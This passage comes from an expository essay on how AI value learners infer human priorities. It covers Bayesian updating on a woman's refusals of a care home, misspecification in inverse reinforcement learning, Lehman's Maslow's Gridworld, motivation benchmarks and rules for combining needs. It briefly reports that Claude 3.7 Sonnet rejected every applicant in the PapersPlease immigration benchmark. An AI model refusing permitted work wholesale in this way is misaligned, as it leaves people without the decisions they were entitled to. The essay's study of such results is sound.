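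Each refusal is 16 times as probable if self-direction decides (0.8 / 0.05 = 16), so by Bayes' rule it multiplies the odds in favour of self-direction by 16. Those odds start at 1 to 99. They rise to 16 to 99 after the first refusal (a probability of 14%), 256 to 99 after the second (72%) and 4,096 to 99 after the third (98%). The table gives the probability that self-direction decides for this starting point and two others.

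| Refusals | Starting at 1% | Starting at one in a million | Starting at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 0.002% | 0 |
| 2 | 72% | 0.03% | 0 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.4% | 0 |
| 5 | 99.99% | 51% | 0 |
| 6 | Over 99.99% | 94% | 0 |

Each of her refusals multiplies the learner's odds by 16, so five refusals raise odds of one in a million to roughly even. If the learner starts at zero, it stays there however often she refuses.

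The figure of 98% assumes that she considered each offer separately. If she made up her mind once and then repeated her answer, three refusals provide little more evidence than one, and the probability should be nearer 14%. The figure also assumes that nothing else could explain her choice. Suppose the care home doesn't take dogs and she would refuse any home that made her give hers up. An assistant with only the two hypotheses would still become 98% sure that she cares most about running her own life, and it might recommend a flat in a building that bans pets.

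### Careless, mistaken or already safe

A learner confined to Maslow's ladder has to explain the refusals without supposing that she puts self-direction first. Unfortunately this is easy.

The learner could conclude that she is careless, which the noisy-choice rule allows. If she reliably seeks safety, the probability of three refusals in a row is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. If she cares only about safety but chooses at random, it is 1 in 8. The refusals are therefore a thousand times more likely if she is careless, and the learner will start to discount her other choices too.

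It could conclude that she believes the flat is safer than it is, or that she is already safe enough, so safety no longer motivates her. Maslow's own theory allows the second explanation, since he thought that most healthy adults in a peaceful society have largely satisfied their need for safety. A ladder with a sensible threshold would therefore predict many comfortable people's choices fairly well. Its mistakes would mostly involve people who really are in danger and still put something else first, and these are often the people a helper most needs to understand.

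The four explanations suggest different kinds of help.

| Explanation | Help it suggests | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| She is careless | Let her daughter decide | She gives the same answer ten times running |
| She is mistaken | Show her the figures on falls | She repeats the figures accurately and still refuses |
| She is already safe enough | Do nothing until she has a fall | She has a fall and still refuses |
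| She puts self-direction first | Fit handrails and an alarm in the flat | She moves happily to a home where staff run her day |

The learner could test each of its three explanations, but if all three fail and it is confined to the ladder, it can't explain her choice except as a mistake. It could decide that she misunderstood the figures on falls, or that the fall has confused her. Even if she told it that she would rather run her own life, it would have to treat her words as another mistake.

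Maslow listed exceptions to his order of needs, so he would not have given them zero probability. A designer can do so by accident, by leaving out a kind of person when choosing which people the value learner should consider possible. For the bachelor's thesis *Can Social Concepts Support Value Conflict Resolution in Language Models?*, Biro (2026) asked two small language models to predict what people would do in a set of dilemmas, given scores for how strongly each person felt Maslow's five needs. Most of the profiles changed the predictions only slightly. Biro calls the combination of strong safety and self-actualization needs "psychologically implausible", but deliberately included people with both to see how the models would handle them. A designer who shared that view and left them out would rule out, for example, a frightened refugee who cares most about finishing her novel.

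### Why more observation doesn't settle it

Giving the learner more hypotheses creates a different problem, because several may fit a person's behaviour equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove how serious this can be. They divide a person into a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all her biases, habits and blunders. They also assume the learner knows exactly what she would do in every situation, which no real learner could.

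Even then, any reward function fits her behaviour, because one can always pair it with a planner that produces the same behaviour regardless of what she wants. For example, "she wants only safety" fits the older woman's refusals if her planner always outputs "stay in the flat".

The natural reply is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could produce an explanation, and show that this doesn't help. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to reproduce her behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a description of the behaviour itself. But three absurd explanations add almost nothing to that description:

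- She wants nothing, and simply behaves this way.
- What she wants, at every moment, is to do exactly what she does.
- What she wants is to avoid doing whatever she does, and she always picks the worst option.

A sensible explanation would have to include how much she values her independence, how badly she judges the risk of falling, and when she forgets things. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this takes a much longer program, but they offer that claim as a conjecture. They prove that reversing both halves of an explanation, what she wants and how she pursues it, adds very little length. So if "she wants independence and is fairly good at getting what she wants" is simple, "she hates independence and is fairly good at avoiding what she wants" is about as simple.

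A milder version of the problem appears when the assistant has a third hypothesis. Suppose it starts with a probability of 90% that the woman wants safety and chooses carefully, 9% that she wants safety but chooses at random, and 1% that self-direction determines her choice. After three refusals, the probability of random choice is 68% and the probability of self-direction is 31%. Self-direction becomes the most probable explanation only after the fifth refusal. If the assistant also considered the hypothesis that she thinks the flat is safer, and that hypothesis also gave each refusal a probability of 0.8, the assistant could not distinguish it from self-direction, however many times she refused. Showing her the figures on falls and asking again might distinguish them immediately.

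Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, summarise when a learner can work out a person's reward function from her behaviour. It can do so if she is fully rational and it can choose a series of tasks for her. Researchers have relaxed the assumption of rationality somewhat, but without any such assumption the problem has no solution. Leike and colleagues also note that demonstrating a preference is often a poor way to communicate it. Someone who wants coffee at eight every morning can say so in one sentence, which is much easier than making it herself for several days while a machine watches.

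Assuming Maslow's ladder fixes what everyone wants, which is what the learner was supposed to find out. The ladder can't be rejected just for being an assumption, because every learner needs one that it can't get from behaviour. A learner could instead assume something about how people make mistakes, for instance that someone who knows the facts, has time to think and keeps making the same choice is probably choosing what matters to her. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people constantly judge one another's motives and often agree, so they must share some assumptions of this kind. Those judgements also vary between cultures, and even with the order in which someone asks the questions, so this approach is fallible too. But it lets the woman's answers change the learner's estimate of her priorities.

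### Noticing that nothing fits

Assuming a single ladder of needs is one example of misspecification, in which the truth lies outside the hypotheses a learner can consider. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) take it as well known that the standard models of how people choose are misspecified in most applications, and set out to find exactly which errors each model can tolerate. Their follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), reports that a very mild error in the model can produce a very large error in the inferred reward.

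These results concern errors about how wants lead to behaviour, while the ladder is an error about the wants themselves. But a learner that has ruled out the woman's real priority will misjudge her reliability or her beliefs to explain what she does, and it will carry those errors into its next piece of advice.

A learner can also be wrong about which options a person had. Freedman, Shah and Dragan studied this problem, as Skalse and Abate note. Suppose the woman's daughter never invited her to move in, but the assistant believes the woman had that option. It will infer that she doesn't care much for company.

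The usual remedies are to add realistic detail to the model by hand or to learn the model of human choice from data. The machine can also check whether any of its hypotheses fits. Andreea Bobu and colleagues proposed this in 2020 for robots that people correct by pushing on the arm. The robot estimates how well its best hypothesis explains the push. If the fit is poor, the robot learns less from that push, so it doesn't draw a confident conclusion from a correction it can't interpret.

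In the woman's case, the warning sign would be how consistent her supposed carelessness is. Someone who chose at random would refuse the flat about half the time, so three refusals out of three would happen one time in eight, but ten out of ten only about one time in a thousand. After ten straight refusals, the assistant should suspect that its list is missing something. The check doesn't show what is missing, so the assistant should ask her. Learning less from her refusals would do harm if the assistant then fell back on recommending the care home.

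### Is the ladder harmless as a starting point?

A defender of Maslow's hierarchy could accept all of this and say that no sensible designer would set any probability to zero. The hierarchy would then be only a first guess, which three refusals could overturn. This is the best defence of using Maslow in a value learner, and the calculation at the start of this section supports it.

The first guess still matters because an assistant has to act before it has seen much. Suppose that 30 out of 100 older people in the woman's situation put self-direction first. About 24 of those 30 would refuse a first offer of the care home, and so would three or four of the other 70. Nearly nine in ten of the people who refuse once would therefore put self-direction first. An assistant that started with a 1% estimate that each person puts self-direction first would raise it to only 14% after one refusal, and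 would press the care home on them again. They would have to refuse a second time before it treated self-direction as their likely priority.

A person who is ill, tired or used to doing what officials suggest may say what she wants only once and then give in, and the assistant will count her acceptance as evidence for its assumed order of needs. It could also stop gathering evidence altogether. If it shows her only the safest homes, she can't choose a less safe one, and it will record that she always chooses safety. The assistant can revise its prior in practice only if she has real alternatives and can easily refuse its suggestion before anyone sells her flat.

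Assuming a fixed order of needs would help most when a helper knows nothing about someone, that person may be severely deprived, and a wrong guess is easy to undo. Volunteers at a flood shelter should hand out blankets and soup before they ask people about their careers. They don't need to think that everyone ranks warmth above self-respect, since anyone can refuse a blanket. A paramedic who treats an unconscious stranger has a similar reason for putting survival first. But neither case supports the whole order, because both rest on the much weaker assumption that most people who are freezing or bleeding want it to stop. We can't infer from this whether love comes before esteem or whether an older woman should leave a flat that is only fairly safe.

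### Maslow's Gridworld

In *Machine Love*, Lehman (2023) built a simulated world on Maslow's order of needs to show that giving people what they choose can be bad for them. Many recommendation systems treat time spent on a service as a sign that people want it, which makes addiction look like satisfaction.

In Maslow's Gridworld, a simulated person moves around a grid where certain squares meet one of the five needs. Each need's level drops a little at every step, and the need counts as unmet when its level is below a threshold. The person always attends to the lowest unmet need. They wander until they find a square that meets it, then stay until the need is fully satisfied or a lower one becomes urgent. They remember the squares they have found and later return to the most attractive one, which is not always the one that works best.

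In the supportive version of this world, the more attractive a square is, the faster it meets the need. The adversarial version adds squares for belonging that are very attractive but meet that need slowly, like a social media feed designed to hold people's attention. Across 40 runs, the simulated person had fewer needs met on average in the adversarial world, although it spent more time engaged with the squares. The slower the extra squares worked, the worse it did.

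Lehman then used a program to redesign the belonging squares, starting from the supportive world. When the program optimised for the number of needs met, engagement rose too. When it optimised for engagement, both rose at first, but the number of needs met later fell as the grid filled with attractive squares that barely met the need for belonging.

The simulated person is built to follow Maslow's hierarchy, so it can't write poetry until it has had enough company. This is partly why the slow squares do so much damage. In one log from the adversarial world, it cycles between 75 minutes of work, 280 minutes of social media and 75 minutes of eating, and never reaches its higher needs. A lonely person who wrote poems anyway would lose less. The general lesson doesn't depend on the hierarchy, because people can spend hours on something that does them little good whatever order their needs come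 in. Lehman likewise said his point was that a richer model of people is better than treating every choice as a sign of what they want, not that Maslow's hierarchy is "literally true".

A learner that assumed Maslow's order would model this simulated person perfectly, so success in the gridworld would be poor evidence that it could model the older woman.

The paper's other experiments used davinci-003, an OpenAI language model now several generations old. Lehman turned the simulated person's movements into plain descriptions, such as "met with friends" or "browsed social media", and prompted the model to judge, as a thoughtful friend would, whether the person was flourishing. Its answer was consistently yes for the supportive world and no for the adversarial one. Redesigning the world to get more favourable judgements from the model also met more needs than either original version did.

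The next experiment comes closest to the problem of the woman's refusals. Lehman created two kinds of user who spent equally long on social media. One kind was addicted, and the other had found a community there that met their needs for belonging, esteem and self-expression. The model that judged only from behaviour wrongly concluded that the second kind were not flourishing. When it could ask users how they felt, it told the two apart reliably. The experiment is a good illustration of how asking people can resolve questions that their behaviour leaves open. It is weak evidence that the method would work on people, because the users were language models instructed to play one kind of person or the other, and many real addicts would say that they were fine.

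Lehman also tested whether the model could work out people's attachment styles, meaning how comfortable they are with closeness, from simulated diaries about a relationship. Once it had at least four entries and was 95% confident, it again did best on typical cases, making no mistakes when both partners were secure or when one was anxious and the other distant. But it usually classed an insecure person with a secure partner as secure.

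### Benchmarks that borrow the ladder

Three recent benchmarks test language models with categories from theories of motivation. They differ in whether they use only a theory's list of needs or also its ranking of those needs.

*PAPERSPLEASE* (Myung, Park and colleagues, 2025) casts six models as immigration inspectors in a video game's fictional country. Applicants with incomplete papers explain why they want to enter, and each story illustrates one of Alderfer's three groups of needs. Someone fleeing a drought has an existence need, someone looking for a lost mentor has a relatedness need, and a programmer invited to a conference has a growth need. The instructions warn of severe consequences for wrongly admitting people, but allow a very limited number of exceptions on moral grounds. The table shows how many of 100 stories of each kind the models approved.

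| Model | Existence | Relatedness | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 99 | 47 | 74 |
| Qwen3 14B | 89 | 53 | 63 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 83 | 11 | 47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83 | 91 | 96 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41 | 11 | 43 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet rejected every applicant, but when it had to admit one of three, it favoured those with existence needs, as GPT-4o mini and Qwen3 did. Its refusals are therefore better evidence of how it treats rules than of how it ranks needs. The full set of 3,700 scenarios also varies the applicants' gender, race and religion, and some models approved fewer Black, Asian, Muslim or Hindu applicants.

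In this benchmark, Myung and colleagues assume that Alderfer's order is the human standard. They describe models that depart from it as possibly less aligned with people, but they report no human decisions for comparison. Alderfer's theory is also the wrong standard for the task, because it concerns the order in which people pursue their own needs, whereas an inspector has to decide which stranger's claim is strongest. The German experiments on sharing firewood would be a closer comparison, because participants had to weigh strangers' claims.

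The stories may also differ in ways unrelated to needs. The programmer in the sample story offers to strengthen the country's technology, while the applicant looking for a mentor offers the country nothing. An inspector could prefer the programmer because the country would benefit, which might explain why most of the models approved growth stories more often than relatedness stories.

In *MOTIVEBENCH*, Yong, Lian and colleagues (2025) test language models on descriptions of 200 people in everyday situations, with three multiple-choice questions about each. A model has to infer a person's motive from her behaviour, her behaviour from her motive, or both from her circumstances alone. It gets credit for a situation only if it answers all three questions correctly. GPT-4o scored highest of the 29 models, at 80.89%. Asking models to reason step by step usually lowered their scores. Ten of the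 stronger models averaged 79% on situations about physiological needs and 77% on both safety and self-actualization, but only 70% on esteem and 68% on love and belonging.

MotiveBench sorts Reiss's sixteen desires into Maslow's five levels, although Reiss had no such levels. The order of the levels doesn't affect the scores. Five annotators checked the answer to each question, and the majority view matched the intended answer 93% of the time. Yong and colleagues then corrected questions where it didn't.

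On this test, the correct answer is the motive most people would guess. In one question, a country singer with deep roots in her community has been touring Texas barbecue restaurants and cooking with the owners. The correct answer is that she will write a ballad about it to feel closer to her community. GPT-4o chose a charity concert. The ballad is perhaps more likely, but a real singer might well organise the concert. A model could get full marks by always guessing what a typical person would want, but the same habit leads an assistant to misread a woman who refuses to move into a care home.

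*MultivationBench* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) allows for several motives at once and for the best explanation to change as a story unfolds. It has 1,000 stories told in pictures and text, with 16,092 questions about 4,023 actions. In one story, a woman called Debbie sits alone at a formal dinner and reaches for her phone. At first she seems curious. Two pictures later the phone shows a family photograph, and the better explanation is that she feels isolated and misses her family. Models have to pick all the motives that apply, either from the theories' own labels or from descriptions that fit the story. The table shows how often the best of eight models, and a separate group of three people, chose exactly the right set.

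| Task | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Maslow's needs, as labels | 47.5% | 70.6% |
| Maslow's needs, described in context | 52.9% | 78.6% |
| Reiss's desires, as labels | 38.3% | 60.7% |
| Reiss's desires, described in context | 30.7% | 63.9% |

Every model answered all the questions correctly in fewer than 1% of the stories. Most models added a motive the annotators had not chosen more often than they missed one the annotators had chosen. None of the models in these three benchmarks is among the strongest available now, so the scores are mainly useful for comparing tasks.

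Chung and colleagues say they do not assume people satisfy needs in a strict order, and their scoring does not depend on one. They use an expanded Maslow list of eight needs only as labels. But even an unordered list can build in assumptions about how human motives divide. Three computer science students chose the correct labels after training in Maslow's and Reiss's theories, and their agreement was good. This is evidence that people can learn to apply the labels consistently, but the students would agree about as well if the labels divided motives in the wrong places. On Maslow's list, Debbie's missing her family falls under "love and belonging", as would wanting to chat with the other guests. Reiss's list distinguishes the two because it separates family from social contact.

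A benchmark closer to what a value learner has to do would follow individual people through many choices, including some in which they give up safety for something else. It would then compare the model's prediction of each person's next choice with what that person did. A model that had learned Maslow's order would predict some people well and others badly, and the benchmark would show how many of a person's choices the model needed before its predictions adjusted to someone who doesn't follow that order.

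### Robots with needs of their own

Some engineers also use Maslow's hierarchy to organise what a robot does. *Hierarchical Needs-driven Agent Learning Systems* (Yang, 2023) gives robots five levels of need: safety, basic needs (such as energy and communication), capability, teamwork and learning. A robot must satisfy each level before it considers the next. Safety, which includes the safety of nearby people, comes before energy, reversing the order of Maslow's first two levels.

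A robot's order of needs is a design decision, so studying people could not refute it. Engineers can judge it by whether the robot works, and fixed priorities often make sense for machines. According to Yang's survey *Utility Theory based Cognitive Modeling in the Application of Robotics* (2023), robots built from simple behaviours have long put avoiding obstacles and charging the battery first, and most such systems use a fixed order for simplicity.

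In *Evaluating Human Drives and Needs for a Safe Motivational System*, Waser goes further and looks to human needs for a way to make machines safe. Waser argues that a machine that needed to belong to a community would have a reason not to betray the people in it. Whether or not the argument is right, it concerns what a machine should want.

One product could easily combine the two uses. A care robot that puts safety first in its own order of needs should avoid knocking the older woman over and should reach its charger before its battery runs out. But it would be wrong to conclude from that order that she should live in the care home.

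## Priorities, weights, thresholds and set points compared

An assistant that no longer assumes Maslow's order must still choose a rule for combining the older woman's needs before it can recommend a home. The table applies six such rules to the homes' scores for safety, company and self-direction. Those scores were 9, 4 and 2 for the care home; 5, 3 and 9 for her flat; and 7, 8 and 4 for her daughter's house. Where the table lists three numbers, they are for the three homes in that order.

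| Rule | How it works | Recommended home |
|---|---|---|
| Strict priority | Choose the safest home, and use the other needs only to break ties | Care home |
| Equal weights | Add the scores: 15, 17, 19 | Daughter's house |
| Weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 | Multiply and add: 3.8, 7.0, 5.4 | Flat |
| Safety threshold of 5 | Rule out homes below 5 for safety, then choose the most self-direction | Flat |
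| Safety threshold of 6 | The same, but rule out homes below 6 | Daughter's house |
| Worst-met need | Choose the home whose lowest score is highest: 2, 3, 4 | Daughter's house |

The assistant knows the same things about her in every row, so the different recommendations come entirely from the rules.

A weighted sum is compensatory, meaning that enough of one good can make up for a lack of another. With suitable weights, it can rank any of the three homes first. If company and self-direction share the remaining weight equally, the care home comes first only when safety has more than 60% of the total.

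Weights are exchange rates. With weights of 0.2 for safety and 0.6 for self-direction, one point of self-direction is worth three points of safety. Weights therefore depend on the units in which each need is scored. If the assistant scored safety from 0 to 100 and kept the same weights, the totals would be 20, 16 and 18, and it would recommend the care home. So there is little use in asking her how important safety is on a scale from 0 to 1. It would be better to ask how much control over her days she would give up to halve her risk of a fall.

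Choosing by the worst-met need also requires comparable scales, because a 4 for company has to be as bad as a 4 for safety. It ignores everything except the lowest score, so a home that scores 4 on every need beats one that scores 10, 10 and 3. Strict priority and thresholds compare homes on one need at a time, which is an advantage if nobody knows how to compare loneliness with danger.

Small changes in the options can show which rule fits someone. Suppose the lift in her building breaks down, and the flat's safety score falls from 5 to 4.5. With weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, the flat's total falls only from 7.0 to 6.9 and it stays well ahead, but with a threshold of 5, she has to move. If her self-direction at her daughter's house fell from 4 to 2.5, that house would still win by 17.5 to 17 under equal weights, but the flat would now win if the options were compared by their worst-met need.

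### Strict priority and the single score

Most value learners store what they learn as one number per outcome, and strict priority fits that format badly. If scores are whole numbers, a designer can still encode strict priority by counting each point of safety as 121, each point of company as 11 and each point of self-direction as 1. Full marks for company and self-direction then add up to 120, which is less than one point of safety. The care home scores 1,135, the daughter's house 939 and the flat 647.

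The trick fails once scores can take finer values. The home where residents stay in their rooms scored 9.1 for safety and 0 for everything else, so strict priority puts it ahead of the care home. These weights put it behind, with a total of only 1,101, because a tenth of a point of safety adds just 12.1. A larger weight on safety would restore the order for tenths of a point but not for thousandths.

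If safety can take any value on a continuous scale, no formula works, however complicated. The economist Gerard Debreu proved this in 1954. The argument needs only two goods, here safety and company:

1. Suppose some function gives every combination of safety and company a number, and better combinations get higher numbers.
2. At each level of safety, full company gets a higher number than no company, so there is a gap between the two numbers.
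3. Any gain in safety outweighs any amount of company. The gap for a higher level of safety therefore lies entirely above the gap for a lower one, and no two gaps overlap.
4. Every gap contains at least one fraction, so each level of safety has a fraction that it shares with no other level.
5. But a continuous scale has more points than there are fractions, so no such function exists.

Designers measure safety with limited precision, so the theorem need not stop them. Risk causes a more practical problem. Suppose the care home's manager offers the woman a place with her dog, which would raise the home's score for company from 4 to 5. There is a small chance that the offer will fall through and leave her in the flat. Under strict priority, she has to refuse and take a place without the dog, even if that chance is one in a billion, because the gamble slightly lowers her expected safety.

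Von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom requires a break-even chance at which she would be indifferent between the gamble and the ordinary place, but under strict priority there isn't one. A learner that used the weights of 121, 11 and 1 would wrongly predict that she accepts any risk up to 2.2%. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, note that Hausner dropped the continuity axiom in 1953 to allow utilities with several dimensions, which are lists of numbers compared entry by entry.

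Continuity is probably a fair assumption for most people. Almost anyone will cross a busy road to buy a better sandwich, accepting a tiny risk of death for a small pleasure. A learner should need strong evidence before concluding that someone gives safety strict priority.

### A compromise that no weights favour

Weighted sums have a different limitation, which is that an undominated option can lose at every weight. Suppose three new homes score (9, 1), (1, 9) and (4, 4) for safety and self-direction. All three are undominated. If safety has weight w and self-direction 1 − w, the totals are 1 + 8w, 9 − 8w and 4. The first two totals always add up to 10, so at least one is 5 or more, and the (4, 4) home never ranks first.

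*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) describes the general problem with linear weighting. When all the undominated options are plotted on a chart, the line through them may curve inwards in places, and no linear weighting favours the options on those inward curves.

A learner that considered only weighted sums would badly misread a woman who kept choosing the balanced home. Under the noisy-choice rule, the probability of that choice is at most one in three, which it reaches only if she chooses at random. Each time she makes this sensible compromise, the learner therefore assigns a higher probability to her being careless.

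Rules with diminishing returns can avoid this, because they give the first few points of a need more weight than the last few. Multiplying the two scores gives 9, 9 and 16, so the balanced home ranks first. Adding their square roots gives 4 for all three homes, so the balanced home ranks first only if returns diminish faster than they do with a square root. It also ranks first if she compares the homes by their worst-met need.

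A defender of weights could reply that a mixture of the two extreme homes is better than the compromise. If she spent half of each year in each, she would average 5 for both needs. This is a good reply when people can alternate, as someone might between quiet weekdays and weekends with her family. But it doesn't help if she can afford only one home. Choosing by coin toss would give her an expected score of 5 for each need, but either home would actually score 1 for one of them.

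Designers sometimes choose weights so that a large difference on one goal always decides the outcome, while other goals can outweigh a small one. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) describes how to train programs that search for information to answer questions. Each attempt scores from 0 to 1 for the accuracy of its answer, plus up to 0.25 for useful progress in the search. A fully correct answer therefore always beats a completely wrong one, but a half-correct answer with full marks for searching totals 0.75 and beats an answer that scores 0.6 for accuracy and nothing for searching.

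Suppose the assistant treated safety as the main goal and self-direction as a bonus, with both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The care home would score 0.95, the daughter's house 0.80 and the flat 0.725, so safety would still decide among the original three. The home with the locked-away residents would score 0.91, below the care home, so the assistant would no longer recommend it for a tenth of a point of extra safety.

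### Is one reward enough?

David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton argued in *Reward is Enough* (2021) that intelligence and all its associated abilities serve to maximise reward, by which they meant a scalar, or single number. They acknowledged that an agent can have several objectives, but held that one number can represent weighted combinations of them. They also argued that methods for special cases rarely generalise, while a general method for maximising one reward would solve the special cases too.

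Vamplew and his co-authors replied that linear weights miss some compromises and that no scalar can represent strict priority. They also argued that methods for lists of rewards are more general than methods for a single reward, because a single reward is a list with one entry.

The objection about missed compromises applies only to linear sums. The lowest score and the product of the scores are single numbers too, and both favour the balanced home. What matters more is which goals any single reward can represent, and Bowling and his co-authors answered that question exactly. They proved that a reward function can represent preferences over possible histories if and only if the preferences meet five conditions, and they published a computer-checked version of the proof:

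- **Completeness:** of any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence:** a preference between two prospects stays the same when one mixes each, in the same proportion, with a third.
- **Continuity:** there is a break-even gamble between a better and a worse prospect that is exactly as good as one in the middle.
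- **Temporal γ-indifference:** an experience adds the same reward whatever follows it, though it may discount what follows.

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) emphasises that completeness excludes goals with incomparable parts. Strict priority breaks continuity. Thresholds can break independence, as the three homes illustrate. Suppose the woman needs an expected safety of at least 6 and wants as much self-direction as that limit allows. She prefers her daughter's house to the flat because the house meets the limit with 7 and the flat, with 5, does not.

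Now suppose that, whichever she chooses, a coin toss might send her to the care home instead. The gamble between the flat and the care home has an expected safety of 7 and an expected self-direction of 5.5. The gamble between the daughter's house and the care home has 8 and 3. Both gambles pass, so she now prefers the one with the flat. Her preference has reversed, although the coin and the care home are the same in both gambles. Bowling and colleagues construct a similar reversal for machines that maximise one reward while keeping the average of another above a limit.

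The reversal is a good reason not to apply a safety limit to an average. She will live in only one home, and the chance that she might have lived elsewhere does not make a dangerous flat safer. A designer could instead subtract a large penalty from the score of every home below the limit, which is compatible with a single reward. But she will still accept a small enough chance of an unsafe home if the penalty is finite, and an infinite penalty violates continuity.

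Ordinary needs fit the fifth condition poorly. An evening with friends is worth more after a lonely week than after a week of visitors, so the values of separate evenings don't add up. The usual solution is to include the person's current loneliness in the description of their situation and let the reward depend on it. Bowling and colleagues recommend a similar fix for goals that involve avoiding risk.

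This also weakens one of Vamplew and colleagues' arguments from biology. They point out that pain requires an immediate response while hunger can go unmet for hours or days, and conclude that a single signal couldn't combine the two. But a reward that depends on the state of the body could give relief from pain a high weight immediately and increase the value of food over the day.

Their argument about changing goals is more persuasive. An agent that keeps its rewards separate can learn about all of them at the same time and adjust almost immediately when their relative importance changes. Suppose the woman has a fall and then cares twice as much about safety. An assistant that kept the three scores can raise the weight from 0.2 to 0.4 and find that the flat still scores highest, with 8.0 against 6.8 for her daughter's house. An assistant that stored a single number for each home has to learn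 her preferences again.

According to *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), most methods for aligning AI systems optimise a single objective, so someone has to choose a function that merges several goals into one. The paper recommends that benchmarks report results for every goal separately, so people can see what a merged score hides. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) adds that designers shouldn't combine limits and performance goals as weighted terms in one sum, because some goals should not be traded away in a given context.

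### Training a machine to follow priorities

In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022), a program learns to follow strict priorities among its goals by keeping a separate reward for each one. It estimates how much of each reward every action will bring. It first keeps only the actions whose estimate for the most important goal is within a small tolerance of the best. From those it keeps the best for the second goal, and so on.

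The size of the tolerance can change the recommendation. Suppose an assistant puts safety first and self-direction second, and allows some tolerance for safety only. It recommends the care home with a tolerance of 0, the daughter's house with a tolerance of 2, and the flat with a tolerance of 4.

A tolerance, unlike a threshold, depends on the best option available. Suppose a new home becomes available that scores 10 for safety and 0 for everything else. With a tolerance of 2, the daughter's house is no longer safe enough to consider. The care home is still safe enough and offers more self-direction than the new home, so the assistant switches from the daughter's house to the care home. Adding a home that the assistant would never recommend has changed its advice, which would not happen with a fixed threshold.

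Skalse and colleagues prove that one version of their method settles on behaviour that follows the priorities exactly. The proof requires the program to try every action in every situation infinitely often, and the tolerance to be smaller than any real difference between actions. A designer usually can't know that difference in advance. For any tolerance τ, though, they show that the eventual loss on the most important goal is at most

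τ / (1 − γ)

where γ, the discount factor, is how much a reward one step later counts compared with a reward now. With a tolerance of 0.1, the limit is 1 if γ is 0.9 and 10 if γ is 0.99. A tolerance that looks negligible for one decision can add up over many.

The researchers tested three versions of the strict-priority method against three methods that maximise reward under a safety limit. In one task, a program had to reach a goal on a grid while avoiding unsafe squares, and a tenth of its moves went in a random direction. The safest program used strict priority and earned no reward. Under strict priority this counts as success, because even a slight gain in safety outweighs reaching the goal. The other two strict-priority programs were about as safe as two of the safety-limit programs and earned the most reward.

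In another task, a simulated car had to get through a busy junction. None of the programs learned to avoid collisions better than a car that acted at random, but they did get better at reaching their destination. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully, but a designer who put safety first would presumably want a real car to stop.

Their method has an advantage over safety limits because nobody has to know beforehand how much safety is achievable, but it doesn't make the program safe while it is still learning. Other researchers combine priorities with thresholds, as in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024), so that the program turns to the next goal once it has enough of the first.

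### Needs with a best level

All these rules treat more of a good as better or, above a threshold, as no worse. For food, warmth and perhaps company, too much is also bad. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, model such needs with set points. An animal's drive is the distance between its current state and its set points:

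D = (Σ |h* − h|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Here h is the current level of one need, h* is its set point, and Σ sums over all the needs. The numbers n and m control how quickly drive grows as the gaps between h and h* widen. The reward for an action is how much it reduces drive.

When n and m are both 2, drive is the straight-line distance. If an animal is 3 units short of food and 4 units short of water, its drive is √(9 + 16) = 5. A meal that supplies 3 units of food reduces the drive to 4, so the reward is 1. The same meal would give a different reward in other states.

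| State before the meal | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short of food only | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Short of food and water | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Short of neither | 0 | 3 | −3 |

An animal that has eaten enough is therefore worse off if it eats more. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies the same idea to salt, which becomes unrewarding once the animal reaches its set point. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) restates the problem as minimizing the expected distance from the set points.

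Keramati and Gutkin usually make n larger than m, so that the same amount of food is worth more to a hungrier animal. If n is 4 and m is 2, reducing a single gap from 4 to 3 brings a reward of 7, while reducing it from 1 to 0 brings a reward of 1.

The second row of the table resembles Maslow's idea of an urgent need dominating the others, since thirst reduces the value of a meal. Keramati and Gutkin cite experiments in which hunger inhibited sexual behaviour and a lack of calcium reduced the appetite for phosphorus. But their model does not rank needs in a fixed order. A large enough gap in any need reduces the reward of meeting the others. If company were one of the needs, extreme loneliness would make food less rewarding.

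Extending the model to companionship would be risky, however. The extended model would imply that frightened people gain less from friendship, which the South African, Chinese and Belgian surveys did not find. Keramati and Gutkin designed their model for bodily quantities such as temperature and blood sugar, and their evidence comes mostly from animals.

Set points would also change the assistant's advice. Suppose the score for company now measures how much of it each home provides, and the woman's set point is 10 for every need. The distances from her set points are 10.0 for the care home, 8.7 for the flat and 7.0 for her daughter's house, so her daughter's house is best. If her set point for company is 5, because a full house tires her, the distances become 8.1, 5.5 and 7.3, and the flat is best. A learner that assumed more company is always better could not represent this reason for refusing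 her daughter's invitation.

Keramati and Gutkin prove that if an animal discounts the future, maximising its total reward also minimises its total distance from its set points. Without discounting, total reward depends only on the first and last states. An animal could starve for a week and then eat, and the reward from the meal would exactly cancel the earlier punishment. Discounting gives the animal a reason to return to its set points as soon as possible.

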